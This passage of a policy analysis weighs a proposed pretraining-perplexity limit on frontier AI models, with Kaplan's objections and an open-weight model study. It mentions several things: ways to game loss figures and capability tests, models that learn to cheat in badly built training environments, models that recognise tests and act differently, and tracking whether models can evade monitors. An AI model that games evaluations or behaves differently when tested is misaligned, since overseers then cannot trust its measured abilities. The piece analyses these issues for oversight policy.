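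Unlike the chemical thresholds, this would be a ceiling, closer to the Seveso rule that a new upper-tier site can't start work before the authority has given its conclusions. It would also rest on an agreement between companies, with no authority behind it.

Perplexity has advantages over compute. If a better algorithm produces the same predictor with a sixth of the operations, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same, so the efficiency gain doesn't take the model out of scope. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before the model learns to act as an assistant or an agent.

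Pachocki admits four weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any practical task. Later training can greatly improve a model without lowering its perplexity. Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity can only fall so far, but nobody knows how far. Near that limit, a tiny fall might bring a large jump in ability.

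### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December, in the same post that disclosed how little compute most of the company's 2026 models had used. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's loss figures with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the public index combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

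| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later, a score of 162, so 22 points is about three-fifths of that gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had near-identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

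A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. A perplexity limit would therefore have done little in 2024 but would slow OpenAI more today, though perhaps not for long.

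The second drawback Kaplan names is that a company can very easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter.

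A milder version would be enough to get under a limit. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the company trains its model to give each of these a probability of one in a million. Since −ln(0.000001) is 13.8, these tokens add about 0.13 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then have a measured loss of about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. It could still solve open problems in mathematics as long as it avoided the letter Z.

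An auditor would spot that trick quickly, but others have innocent explanations. Companies change how they split text into tokens for ordinary reasons, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and this changes the loss. If the total surprise in a text is 90, a model that splits the text into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.9, and a model that splits it into 120 has a loss of 0.75. Measuring loss per character would remove this problem. Gaming is harder to define when a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or includes data that happen to worsen its score. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had obscured.

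The third drawback Kaplan sees is that companies that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of producing a model that pursues the wrong goals. A model can learn to cheat if the artificial settings it practises in, called environments, are badly built. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

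The argument is serious, but companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they find worthwhile. A limit on pretraining would make matters worse only to the extent that it made them do more of it, or do it less carefully. Pachocki also proposed limits based on "other measurements", so Kaplan's points are strongest against a version of the plan that uses perplexity alone.

### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

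Open-weight models give a rough answer, because anyone can download them and measure their perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a statistical model to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each one's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

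If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov calls this far from certain. Companies under a limit would move staff and computers to other kinds of training, so scores at a fixed perplexity might rise faster than they did when pretraining was free to improve. The step from GPT-4o to o3, when reinforcement learning was new, took about a year and added 22 points, three times Ivanov's annual rate. Another method as productive as reinforcement learning was then would defeat the limit.

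The study is more reassuring about Ord's worry. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text and other material, and the choice of material hardly changed the result. This suggests that testing on code introduces little bias, although it doesn't rule out a bias for OpenAI's models.

Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Somebody could steal those methods, or a company that left the agreement could catch up very fast. They still support the proposal, because even a partial slowdown gives more time and companies can tighten an agreed standard later. They would like it to restrict research on pretraining methods too, and to have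 a reasonable third party as judge, since Pachocki doesn't name a judge.

### Why tests show only the least a model can do

Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Capability tests in general also give only a lower bound. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has that ability, but a model that fails may lack it, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions.

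GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet a version of it had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in a few months earlier, alongside a stronger model. The failures are decent evidence that it isn't Critical on its own, but they don't show how dangerous it is when another model does part of the work. They also don't show what users could do with it after release, when they have far more time than testers and can add better tools.

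According to 杨, Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

A threshold on measured ability misses some dangerous models even if everybody is honest, because tests don't detect all of a model's abilities. The usual remedy is a margin of safety, such as Google DeepMind's alert score or OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High without proof that it has reached that level. The size of the margin is a guess, because nobody knows how much the tests miss.

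### Kaplan's alternative and its weak points

Kaplan wants companies to go on sharing loss figures and to track three further things:

- the ability of the finished model, using a combined score such as the Epoch index,
- whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models that the public can't use. The measures would fit with Dario Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself.

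Several measures are harder to game than one. Adding reinforcement learning to a model with a poor loss would raise its combined score, and obscuring the loss wouldn't help a company whose model could also evade monitors. But a limit on any test score gives a company a reason to score badly. The company could give the model less time to reason, test it without its best tools, or test an earlier version than the one its staff use. It could do much of this without intending to cheat, just by not trying hard to get a good score. Evaluators inside the company could insist on testing the strongest version with the tools that staff have.

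The measure of research speed is the least settled. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A company near a limit could choose the most convenient interpretation without lying.

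Companies also still control what outsiders may publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on removed material, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't judge it for themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. More access would improve the evaluators' judgement but wouldn't let anyone else check it. Evaluators could give a regulator their full findings in confidence without helping competitors, though even Illinois officials will get only redacted audits.
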